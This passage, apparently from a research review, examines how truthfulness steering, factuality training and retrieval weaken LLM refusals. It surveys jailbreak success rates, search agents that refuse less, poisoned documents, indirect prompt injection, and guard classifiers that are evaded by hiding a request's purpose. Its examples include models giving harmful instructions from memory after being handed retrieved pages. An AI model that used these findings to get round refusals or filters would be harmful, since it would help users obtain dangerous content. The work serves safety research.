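No setting in the table clearly improved truthfulness while keeping refusals intact. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by about 12 points, but refusals of harmful requests largely broke down. At −2, the attack success rate stayed low, but the 1.2-point accuracy gain could be chance on a test drawn from 817 questions. At −1, accuracy fell slightly.

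Two established steering methods also improved TruthfulQA accuracy but raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and TruthX uses a separate network to learn a "truthful" direction. With ITI, the ASR on AdvBench was 26% for Llama 2 7B Chat, 9% for the 13B version and 21% for the 70B version. Mahmoud and colleagues list no rates without ITI for these three models, but Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers to the 330 plain requests in an earlier test by Qi and colleagues.

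The strongest setting also seems to have damaged the model's writing. Some harmful sample answers from the single-direction method begin with broken phrases such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy". Since refusals depend heavily on the first few words, garbling those words could be enough to prevent a refusal.

It is also unclear how much of the change was in truthfulness. As an example of the change, Mahmoud and colleagues show one model refusing a loaded question about race and crime, and another giving a supposedly truthful answer with a crime rate for each group. The rates include 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9 per 100,000 people. The repeated digits suggest that the second model invented them, so although it was more willing to answer, it was probably no more truthful.

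### Attention heads shared by refusal and hallucination

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by an overlap between the parts of the model that produce false answers and the parts that produce refusals. To find them, they switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell:

$$C=I^{\text{wrong}}-I^{\text{right}}$$

If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.8 and the right answer's by 0.3, then $C$ is 0.5, and the head favours the wrong answer. They called such heads hallucination heads. They found refusal heads the same way, using harmful requests and comparing a refusal with a harmful answer.

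Some attention heads were in both groups, and steering towards truthfulness weakened heads in both. When the researchers then disabled the 20 heads that overlapped most and strengthened heads that did not support refusal, the attack success rate rose sharply.

This shows that the heads matter for refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal and hallucination share a mechanism. In both tests, the model had to reply with only the letter A or B, so some of the overlap may come from heads that handle multiple-choice letters. The steering method had already succeeded on the 157 harmful requests, so the refusal heads were more likely to be ones the steering affected. To isolate the role of the 20 shared heads, the researchers would also have to disable 20 other heads chosen at random, and check whether disabling the shared heads made the model more truthful.

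### Is the effect specific to truthfulness?

If a large change to the activations weakens refusals regardless of its direction, the steering results are weak evidence about truthfulness. Steering in a random direction with the same strength would test this. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report this test for their steering experiments, but other researchers have tried random steering.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that random steering could raise the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%. Steering along directions for harmless concepts had comparable effects. Random steering can therefore explain some loss of refusals, but probably not all of an increase from 0.8% to 74.8%. The comparison is rough because the models and steering strengths differ.

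A better explanation for the rest is that some steering vectors happen to point away from refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a direction in models' activations that largely controls whether they refuse. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues compared this refusal direction with steering vectors for several behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and openness, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. Steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 points on plain requests. With simple jailbreak templates, it raised the ASR by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50.

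The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect of steering much better than the meaning of the behaviour, which was a poor guide. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems, for instance, made the models refuse more. Cosine similarity measures the angle, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the attack success rate (ASR) under one type of jailbreak. In Qwen2.5 32B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 raised the ASR by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a vector with a similarity of 0. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

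Li, Fastowski and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector along the refusal direction, and the effect on ASR shrank. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the suspected cause directly. It also suggests developers could steer towards truthfulness with much less harm to refusals if they removed that part first. Mahmoud and colleagues' hallucination direction may simply have overlapped with the refusal direction.

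*Steering Externalities* (2026) supports this reading. Steering vectors learned from harmless data, for purposes such as following instructions or producing a particular file format, also weakened refusals and made jailbreaks more successful. This was partly because the vectors made answers less likely to start with a refusal phrase, as expected from the garbled openings.

Mahmoud and colleagues took their idea of a shared mechanism from Jin and colleagues (2025), whose *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* argues that the two failures follow similar optimisation patterns in models that process images and text. But a common cause wouldn't by itself produce a trade-off, because repairing a weakness behind both failures could reduce both.

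Steering is also a poor proxy for preference training. It pushes every answer in the same direction, with no correction if the push is too strong. Preference training adjusts the weights using examples, which can include refusals of harmful requests, and penalizes drift from the reference model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steered models could give more usable harmful answers than fine-tuned versions of the same models, so steering may exaggerate the risk from training.

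### Fine-tuning with refusal features held fixed

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless commonsense questions, then measured its accuracy and its answers to harmful requests. They expected fine-tuning to weaken the hallucination heads and, because the two sets of heads overlap, the refusal heads too.

Their remedy tries to protect refusals during fine-tuning. First, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They look for features linked to refusal, using about 200 harmful requests, and discard any that are also linked to hallucination. During training, they remove the part of each weight update that lies along the remaining refusal features:

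$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_{S}(g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient that would normally update the weights, $S$ is the space spanned by the refusal features, and $\Pi_S(g)$ is the part of $g$ inside that space. If refusal lay along the first of two axes and the gradient were (3, 4), the method would use (0, 4). The model could still learn the new task, but without changing its weights along the refusal axis.

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The last column of the table shows the results when 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

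| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Commonsense accuracy | TruthfulQA | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, AdvBench, after harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.2% | 34.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 86.0% |
| SFT with LoRA | 80.8% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 55.2% |
| Proposed remedy | 82.7% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

These results do not fit the proposed trade-off well. Ordinary SFT made the model refuse less but no more truthful, while the remedy made it slightly more truthful and left it refusing at least as often as before. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the remedy raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 47.3% to 49.3%, while the attack success rate changed from 0.2% to 0% on AdvBench and from 1.3% to 1.6% on StrongREJECT. Even ordinary SFT barely weakened Qwen's refusals, with attack success rates of 0.2% on AdvBench and 3.5% on StrongREJECT.

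The remedy has better support than the explanation for it. After training with harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 4.0% when the researchers protected the refusal features and 40.0% when they protected 100 randomly chosen features per layer, so the choice of features matters. The accuracy benefit, though, is smaller than Mahmoud and colleagues claim. They report an average gain of about 19 points over ordinary SFT across seven tasks, but they give the SFT average as 56.2% when the individual scores average 68.7%. Using the correct average, the gain is about 6 points.

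The experiments used only undisguised harmful requests. If an attacker disguises a request, the model may not detect that it is harmful, and protecting the refusal features might not help. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for each model, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge could make it impractical at larger scales.

### Jailbreak tests after factuality training

Chaduvula and colleagues say that F-DPO also improves refusals, but they base this on two examples and report no attack success rate (ASR). In one, a role-play prompt asks for help breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complies, while the F-DPO model declines. In the other, a user wants to arrange a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. The F-DPO model adds warnings but still gives an outline.

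The factuality labels may also include safety judgements. In the examples, GPT-4o-mini gave the DPO model's answers a factuality score of 1 out of 10 because they encouraged illegal or unethical behaviour. If it applied the same reasoning when it labelled the training data, it marked some harmful answers as hallucinated, and F-DPO then taught the models to avoid them. Any improvement in refusals could therefore come from these safety judgements. That might be useful in practice, but it wouldn't show that learning to be accurate makes a model safer.

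The main tests of TruthRL and of the abstention rewards used by Jha and colleagues cover factual, medical and maths questions, so they don't show whether the training weakened refusals of harmful requests. Some production models now hallucinate less and resist jailbreaks better, but their developers change too many things at once to isolate the effect of factuality training.

To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model for factuality and another on the same amount of neutral data, then compare their attack success rates under the same adaptive attacks. The neutral copy is necessary because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations. Researchers would also need to check for over-refusal.

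A test of this would also have to count abstentions separately from refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10. After abstention training, it refuses 70, says "I don't know" to 25 and answers 5. Its attack success rate has halved from 10% to 5%, even though it refuses less often. The 25 abstentions also protect less well than refusals, because a document that supplies the missing facts removes the model's reason to abstain.

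## Does retrieval make an aligned model more likely to give harmful answers?

Most tested models answer more harmful requests when they are given retrieved documents, even if the documents are unaltered text from Wikipedia. The increase is largest when a document contains the harmful answer. When the documents are only on the same subject, the effect varies by model. Models usually give fewer harmful answers with irrelevant documents than with no documents.

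### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from Wikipedia than from memory, as one might expect because a company that uses retrieval can choose its documents. They asked each of eleven models 5,592 harmful questions in three ways: with no documents, with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and with the same paragraphs and permission to use its own knowledge too. They searched about 20 million paragraphs with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

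Eight of the eleven models gave harmful answers much more often when given retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

The paragraphs themselves might have been harmful, so An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B check them. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged at least one of them. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this standard. Llama 3 8B answered harmfully 7.9% of the time with safe sets and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones, which gives the overall rate:

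$$0.947\times 7.9\%\;+\;0.053\times 31.5\%\;=\;7.5\%+1.7\%\;=\;9.2\%$$

The retrieved documents were therefore safe for about 82% of the harmful answers. An unsafe set of documents was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to a harmful answer, but unsafe sets were too rare to explain most of the increase.

The table gives the same breakdown for six of the models. The "all documents" column comes from the formula above.

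| Harmful answers (2025) | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents | Share that came with safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 90% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 90% |
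| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 71% |

GPT-4o's rate more than tripled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed near 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced both models several times since, so these rows don't cover their current models.

Zephyr hardly changed because it was already answering more than a third of the questions. Gemma 7B seemed to be unaffected, probably because it was poor at finding answers in documents and so would often miss harmful ones. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, it got only 43% right, while the other ten models got 64% to 78% right. Gemma declined to answer 22% of these questions, often saying that the documents had no relevant information.

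The document check may have missed some harmful paragraphs, because it counted a paragraph as harmful only when both models flagged it. But missed paragraphs are unlikely to explain the whole effect. About a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be mislabelled to produce the 7.9% for Llama 3 8B, assuming that truly safe documents had no effect and that missed ones were as dangerous as those the check caught. An and colleagues also read a sample and found the check effective.

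A bigger uncertainty is which answers should count as harmful, because the risk categories included unlicensed legal practice and tailored financial advice. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering a legal question may be acceptable if the retrieved documents are legal statutes.

### How a safe document leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues read a sample of harmful answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the documents. For example, one model used a document about why people deny climate change and how to respond to them to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

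Their explanation is that safety training mostly covers questions without documents. An instruction to summarise sources differs from those examples, and a relevant document may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts answering, it draws on whatever it learned in training to give a helpful answer. This would be a case of mismatched generalization, described earlier as a cause of jailbreaks. The study did not look inside the models to test this explanation.

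Some of the paper's other results do fit. Allowing a model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference to how often it answered harmfully, as expected if models were already drawing on memory. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to increase the harm.

Retrieval made some jailbreak attacks less effective. An and colleagues used two methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to optimise jailbreak prompts for Llama 3 8B without documents. Most of these prompts failed when the model also received documents. New prompts optimised with the documents in place worked better, but they lost some of their effect in testing because the jailbreak text changed which paragraphs the retriever fetched. Retrieval can therefore make a model more likely to answer plain harmful requests and still disrupt a jailbreak prompt tuned for a different context. The comparison used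 only 50 questions per model.

### RAG-Safety-Bench

In An and colleagues' study, the questions that retrieved unsafe documents were different from those that retrieved safe ones, and most of them were about malware. Some of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% could therefore come from the questions. RAG-Safety-Bench, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser published in September 2026, avoids this by asking each question under four conditions:

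- no documents
- a Wikipedia article that contains the harmful answer
- articles on the same subject that do not contain it
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds' eggs

The test supplies the documents directly, without a retriever. GPT-4.1 mini checked the documents and found a full answer in 58% of the answer-bearing articles, a partial answer in the other 42%, and no answer in any of the on-topic articles.

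The researchers asked five open models 346 questions across 20 categories of harm. The table shows how often a response contained the specific harmful information in a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 95% or 96% of a sample of 100.

| Gives the harmful answer (2026) | No documents | Answer in document | On-topic documents | Random documents |
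|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave the harmful answer roughly three to six times as often when a document contained it. This confirms the earlier finding that being safe without documents doesn't make a model safe with retrieval. Poor reading explained Gemma 7B's safety, but it doesn't explain the safety of these five models, which each answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when the document had the answer.

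The table measures whether the response contained the information, not whether a judge considered it harmful. Rates of judged harm were lower than the rates in the table, partly because the safety classifiers passed answers that presented the material as history or said it was for educational purposes only. But judged harm was also highest for every model when the document contained the answer, and lowest with random documents.

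With on-topic documents, the rate of answers judged harmful rose clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi, but stayed near or below the no-document rate for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given on-topic articles, it replied that the articles lacked the information, then supplied instructions from memory. Much of Qwen's extra harm probably came from harmful details other than the reference answer, since it gave that answer only slightly more often with on-topic documents than without.

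Tests with random documents show that long text does not always weaken refusals. But part of the apparent benefit of random documents comes from the model abstaining because the documents don't cover the question, which protects less well than refusing. For example, when asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on safety grounds without documents, but with articles about gardening it replied that they did not mention the subject.

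The instructions also changed between conditions. Without documents, the models were told to use their own knowledge, and with documents they were told to use only the documents. A model that followed the instructions would give fewer harmful answers with on-topic or random articles even if its willingness to help had not changed.

The risk from retrieval therefore depends on how often the retriever finds a harmful answer. Suppose it finds one for a share $s$ of harmful questions and fetches on-topic documents for the rest. Using the table, Llama 3.1 8B gives the harmful answer more often with retrieval than without it if

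$$41.3\,s+4.3\,(1-s)>6.4$$

Retrieval makes the model more likely to give harmful answers when $s$, the share of document sets containing harmful material, is above about 6%. The threshold is about 10% for Ministral and 26% for Gemma, while retrieval makes Phi and Qwen less safe at any share. An and colleagues found harmful material in 5.3% of their document sets, so retrieval over Wikipedia could make some of these models less safe and others slightly safer. RAG-Safety-Bench can't show which outcome is more common, because the researchers picked questions that Wikipedia answers.

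The judges disagreed about many individual answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3 and 16% for WildGuard, but it flagged more answers about explosives than either. The differences between conditions were broadly the same with each judge, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

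The benchmark is in English, uses one source of documents, and ran once on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and no production safeguards. Claude models wrote the questions and judged the accuracy of the answers.

### Agents that search for themselves

In the studies so far, researchers gave the model its documents. A search agent is a model that decides whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times before it answers.

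In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built agents on four small open models and GPT-4o mini. They also tested versions of the open models whose refusal direction had been removed by the technique from the previous section. The table shows how often each version refused requests from SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

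| Refusals, SafeArena (2025) | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt | Refusal direction removed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | – |

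All five models refused less often when run as agents. The safety prompt reversed most of this drop for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o mini, but none of it for Qwen or Mistral. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 6 to 12 points, so small differences may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also state that agents built on aligned models often behave less safely than models without refusals. Some of their social bias tests support this, but on SafeArena every agent in the table refused more often than the same model with its refusal direction removed.

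*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using a different measure, harmful answers to the StrongREJECT requests. In plain RAG, the software always searches for the user's exact words and attaches the results. The last column shows agents after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions.

| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (2025) | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Search agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
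|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31% | 70% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 51% | 27% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 17% | 8% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 2% | 11% | 11% | – |

Plain RAG was more harmful than the agent for all three Qwen models, probably because an agent can choose not to search. With the 14B model, the agent was no more harmful than the model without retrieval. Retrieval made little difference on prompts that already contained a jailbreak, since the models answered most of them harmfully anyway.

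The last column shows results from training with PPO. Zhan and colleagues conclude that training an agent only for accuracy makes it more harmful, but their 7B agent trained with GRPO answered 20% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully, down from 27% before training. To keep training stable, they penalized drift from the original model more strongly with GRPO than with PPO, which may have preserved more of the model's refusals.

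Specialised agents can also become less likely to refuse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with the models they run on and reports that several large increases in attack success rate (ASR) came with fewer explicit refusals. Safety fell both in agents that did better than their base models on a science test and in agents that did worse, so greater ability alone doesn't explain the loss.

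Deep-research agents extend retrieval by splitting a task into many searches, collecting sources and writing a long report, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports that giving a model the role of a researcher weakened the internal signal linked to refusal, and that dividing the work into steps left too little harm in any single step to trigger a refusal. The resulting reports were more detailed and dangerous than a standalone model's answers. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that a test that only checks for refusal misses much of this danger, which also depends on how usable the report is and how well it combines scattered information.

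### Relevance, stance and timing

Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety hardly depends on what the model retrieves. Using Llama 3.2 3B, they compared retrieving one document with running repeated searches that each returned ten. They also improved the search queries, so that the agent found relevant documents about three times as often on a fact-checking test. Refusals changed little in either case.

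But every agent in that experiment searched for the harmful subject, so the documents it retrieved were probably at least partly relevant. The experiment varied the amount and accuracy of retrieval but didn't use deliberately irrelevant documents. RAG-Safety-Bench and *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) both used them.

Nawal and colleagues paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages. They graded each page by its relevance to the request and by its stance, which ranged from warning against the behaviour to helping with it. They told eight open models to fetch a particular page and base their response on it. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance).

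The average score rose from 1.80 with no page to 2.66 with relevant pages, and the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. With irrelevant pages, the average was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The instruction to fetch a page was the same for relevant and irrelevant pages, so it alone can't explain the increase.

Pages that warned against the behaviour also raised the score in seven of the eight models.

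| Average harm score, 1 to 5 (2026) | No page | Page that warns against it | Page that helps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Phi-4 mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.86 |

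Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox" and put the average increase at 25%. That figure is the relative rise in the score, from 1.80 to 2.25, and doesn't mean that 25% more answers were harmful. The average rise was about 0.70 points for the four models from the Qwen family and 0.20 for the other four.

The results agree well with those of RAG-Safety-Bench, which tested three of the same models. In both studies, on-topic material without a harmful answer clearly affected Qwen2.5 7B and had little or no effect on Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. This makes it more likely that the differences between models are real and come from how each developer trained its model. Neither study identifies which part of the training is responsible.

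The harmful details usually came from what the model had learned in training, and when the researchers traced them, they often could not find them on the retrieved page. In one case, a page of fire-safety advice led a Qwen model to write a detailed threat that it had refused to write without the page. Hiding the page's subject-specific keywords restored the refusals, even though the warnings were still there. These findings support An and colleagues' suggestion that a relevant document prompts the model to use what it learned in training.

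Timing also had an effect. When the model fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it saw the harmful request, its average score was 2.44 instead of 2.66. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun to act on. Adding an unrelated turn produced only about a third of the improvement, so the longer conversation can't explain all of it.

Hosted models showed much smaller effects. Pages with warnings raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini Flash models by about 0.4 and 0.6. For DeepSeek-V3, fetching the page in an earlier turn made the answers more harmful. Pages with different stances also differ in length, authority and wording, which may also contribute to the differences between columns in the table.

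### Planted documents and hidden instructions

In all of these experiments, the user asks for something harmful and the documents are genuine. In two better-known problems, someone else tampers with the documents, and the user may be innocent.

A planted or "poisoned" document is one that an attacker writes so that a retriever will fetch it and the model will rely on it. The attacker might edit a page in a company's knowledge base or post a false product review on a public forum. A user who asks an ordinary question may then get a false or harmful answer, even from a model faithful to its documents. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a test that measures the damage by the share of final reports that cite the poisoned source.

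In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a document it will read. A web page might contain hidden instructions to recommend a certain shop or send the user's private details elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the model follows these instructions instead of treating them as material to read. If the assistant can send messages or use other tools, the harm can go beyond a bad answer.

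| Problem | Who intends harm | What is in the document | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety loss with genuine documents | Usually the user | Ordinary information | The model answers a request it would otherwise refuse |
| Planted document | A third party | False or harmful claims | The model repeats the claims to the user |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Instructions to the model | The model obeys someone other than the user or developer |

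The categories can overlap, since an attacker can put false claims and instructions on the same page, but each needs its own protection. Carefully controlling the documents makes it harder to plant such content, but An and colleagues found that models gave harmful answers even when the documents were safe. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents helps against injection, but it doesn't train the model to refuse a harmful request from the user.

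### Filters and changes to the pipeline

In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3, used to filter pages before the model read them, flagged only 39% of the pages that helped with the harmful behaviour and 19% of those that warned against it. Summarising the pages, or passing on only the most relevant passages, left the harm score well above its level without retrieval. Both methods keep the subject matter that seems to cause the problem.

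Filtering the final answers reduced harmful responses much more. With the filter, 5.1% of agents' responses were harmful, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. The filter removed most of the harm in both cases, though Nawal and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap. However, its false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, which would be far too high for most products.

When Llama Guard checked the request and the page together, it blocked 86% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. It blocked only 35% of the same harmful pairs' pages when a neutral instruction to summarise replaced the harmful request. The classifier relied mostly on the wording of the request, so a user could get past it by concealing the request's purpose.

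Retrieved text can affect safety classifiers as well as the model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested classifiers with harmless Wikipedia documents added to their input. The documents pushed their verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless questions but could also make them miss unsafe content. Developers therefore need to test a classifier on the mix of questions and documents it will receive in the product.

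### Safety training with retrieved documents

If safety fails because training examples lack documents, one remedy is to include them. Zhan and colleagues did this with SafeSearch, a reinforcement learning method. They mixed about 79,000 factual questions with about 12,000 harmful instructions and let the model search during training. It earned a reward for correct answers to the factual questions. For a harmful instruction, the reward, before overall scaling, was

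$$r=s_{\text{final}}+0.01\sum_{t}0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)$$

Here $s_{\text{final}}$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and from 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The second term scores each search query $q_t$, where $v$ is 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. Later queries count slightly less. A safe query followed by an unsafe one would add 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 3.5), or about −0.02. The query term is much smaller than the score for the answer, but it identifies which step caused the problem.

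| Harmful answers (2025) | 7B agent trained for accuracy | 7B SafeSearch | 3B agent trained for accuracy | 3B SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 2.2% | 51.4% | 14.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| WildTeaming (jailbreak prompts) | 87.3% | 1.9% | 88.6% | 48.9% |

The 7B model answered 54.9% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly both with and without the safety rewards. Simpler defences barely helped the same model. Blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36% to 31%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 35%. These results suggest that unsafe searches were not the main cause of harmful answers, although the two often occurred together.

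Training without the query term gave harmful rates of 8.9%, 5.8% and 3.6% on the three sets, so most of the improvement came from scoring the final answer and only a small part from the query term. SafeSearch also taught the 7B model to search less when a request was harmful. On StrongREJECT, it searched for 5% of requests, down from 69%.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-OSS-20B scored safety during training and in the final tests, so the model may have learned what that judge scores highly. The training instructions came from the same collection as the WildTeaming test prompts, and the agent searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The usefulness tests covered ordinary factual questions, which can't reveal over-refusal. An agent that avoids searching for harmful subjects also gets little training in refusing after it reads a harmful page, which it would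 need to do when a user supplies a harmful document.

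## Does retrieval keep an aligned model's answers factual?

Retrieval makes answers more accurate but not reliable. With web search, models get almost every SimpleQA Verified question right. But in a Stanford study, legal research tools that search curated databases gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. Journalists also found significant problems in 45% of the news answers they got from four assistants. Preference training can make a model follow its documents more closely, but that helps only if the documents are right. Most models also answer too often when the documents don't contain the answer.

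### Five ways a RAG answer can go wrong

Suppose a shop's chat assistant answers from the shop's web pages, and a customer asks how long she has to return shoes. The current returns page gives 30 days, but last year's version gave 60.

| Error | What the model receives | What it replies |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever misses the right document | A page about delivery times | 28 days, a common period at other shops |
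| The document is out of date | Last year's returns page | 60 days |
| The model overrides the document from memory | The current returns page | 28 days |
| The model adds an unsupported claim | The current returns page | 30 days, with free return postage |
| The citation does not support the answer | The current returns page and the delivery page | 30 days, with a link to the delivery page |

The answer of 60 days is false but faithful to the retrieved text. The last answer is true, but a customer can't confirm it by following the link. When the retriever misses the page, the model could still avoid the error by declining to answer.

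Ni and colleagues point out that errors from different stages compound and are hard to trace. Suppose the retriever finds the right page for 90% of questions, 95% of pages are current, and the model follows the page 95% of the time. Suppose the model also adds nothing unsupported in 90% of answers and cites correctly in 90%. If these errors are independent, only about 66% of answers avoid all five.

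Bad documents are common on the open web. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. They also cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other.

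### What preference labels reward when there are documents

Preference training changes how a model uses retrieved documents, but not the retriever or the documents themselves. Labellers who don't read the documents may reward unsupported answers. For example, if a shop's returns page doesn't mention postage or a deadline, an answer that adds free postage may still look more complete, and "28 days" may look more useful than "the pages don't say". This may be why InstructGPT made up more information in tasks based on supplied text after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

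A reward model can prefer a complete answer even when the retrieved documents don't support it. If it does, reinforcement learning will train the assistant to fill gaps in the evidence with unsupported claims. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on questions whose documents lack the answer, where the better response is to abstain, and on answers with missing or excessive citations. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) runs a similar test on legal questions and mixes relevant evidence with distracting material.

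### Context-DPO

Preference pairs can also train a model to follow the documents it is given when they contradict what it learned in training. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) took facts about popular subjects, had GPT-4 write passages around them, and then replaced the facts with false ones. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, and the rejected answer is Charles III, which is correct.

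The researchers trained four models on such pairs with DPO. They compared DPO with SFT on the preferred answers, and with a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and asks what that person would answer. The table shows how often each model followed a passage with one false fact.

| Follows the false passage (2024) | Before | Prompt only | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 77% | 63% | 92% |
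| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 33% | 37% | 70% |
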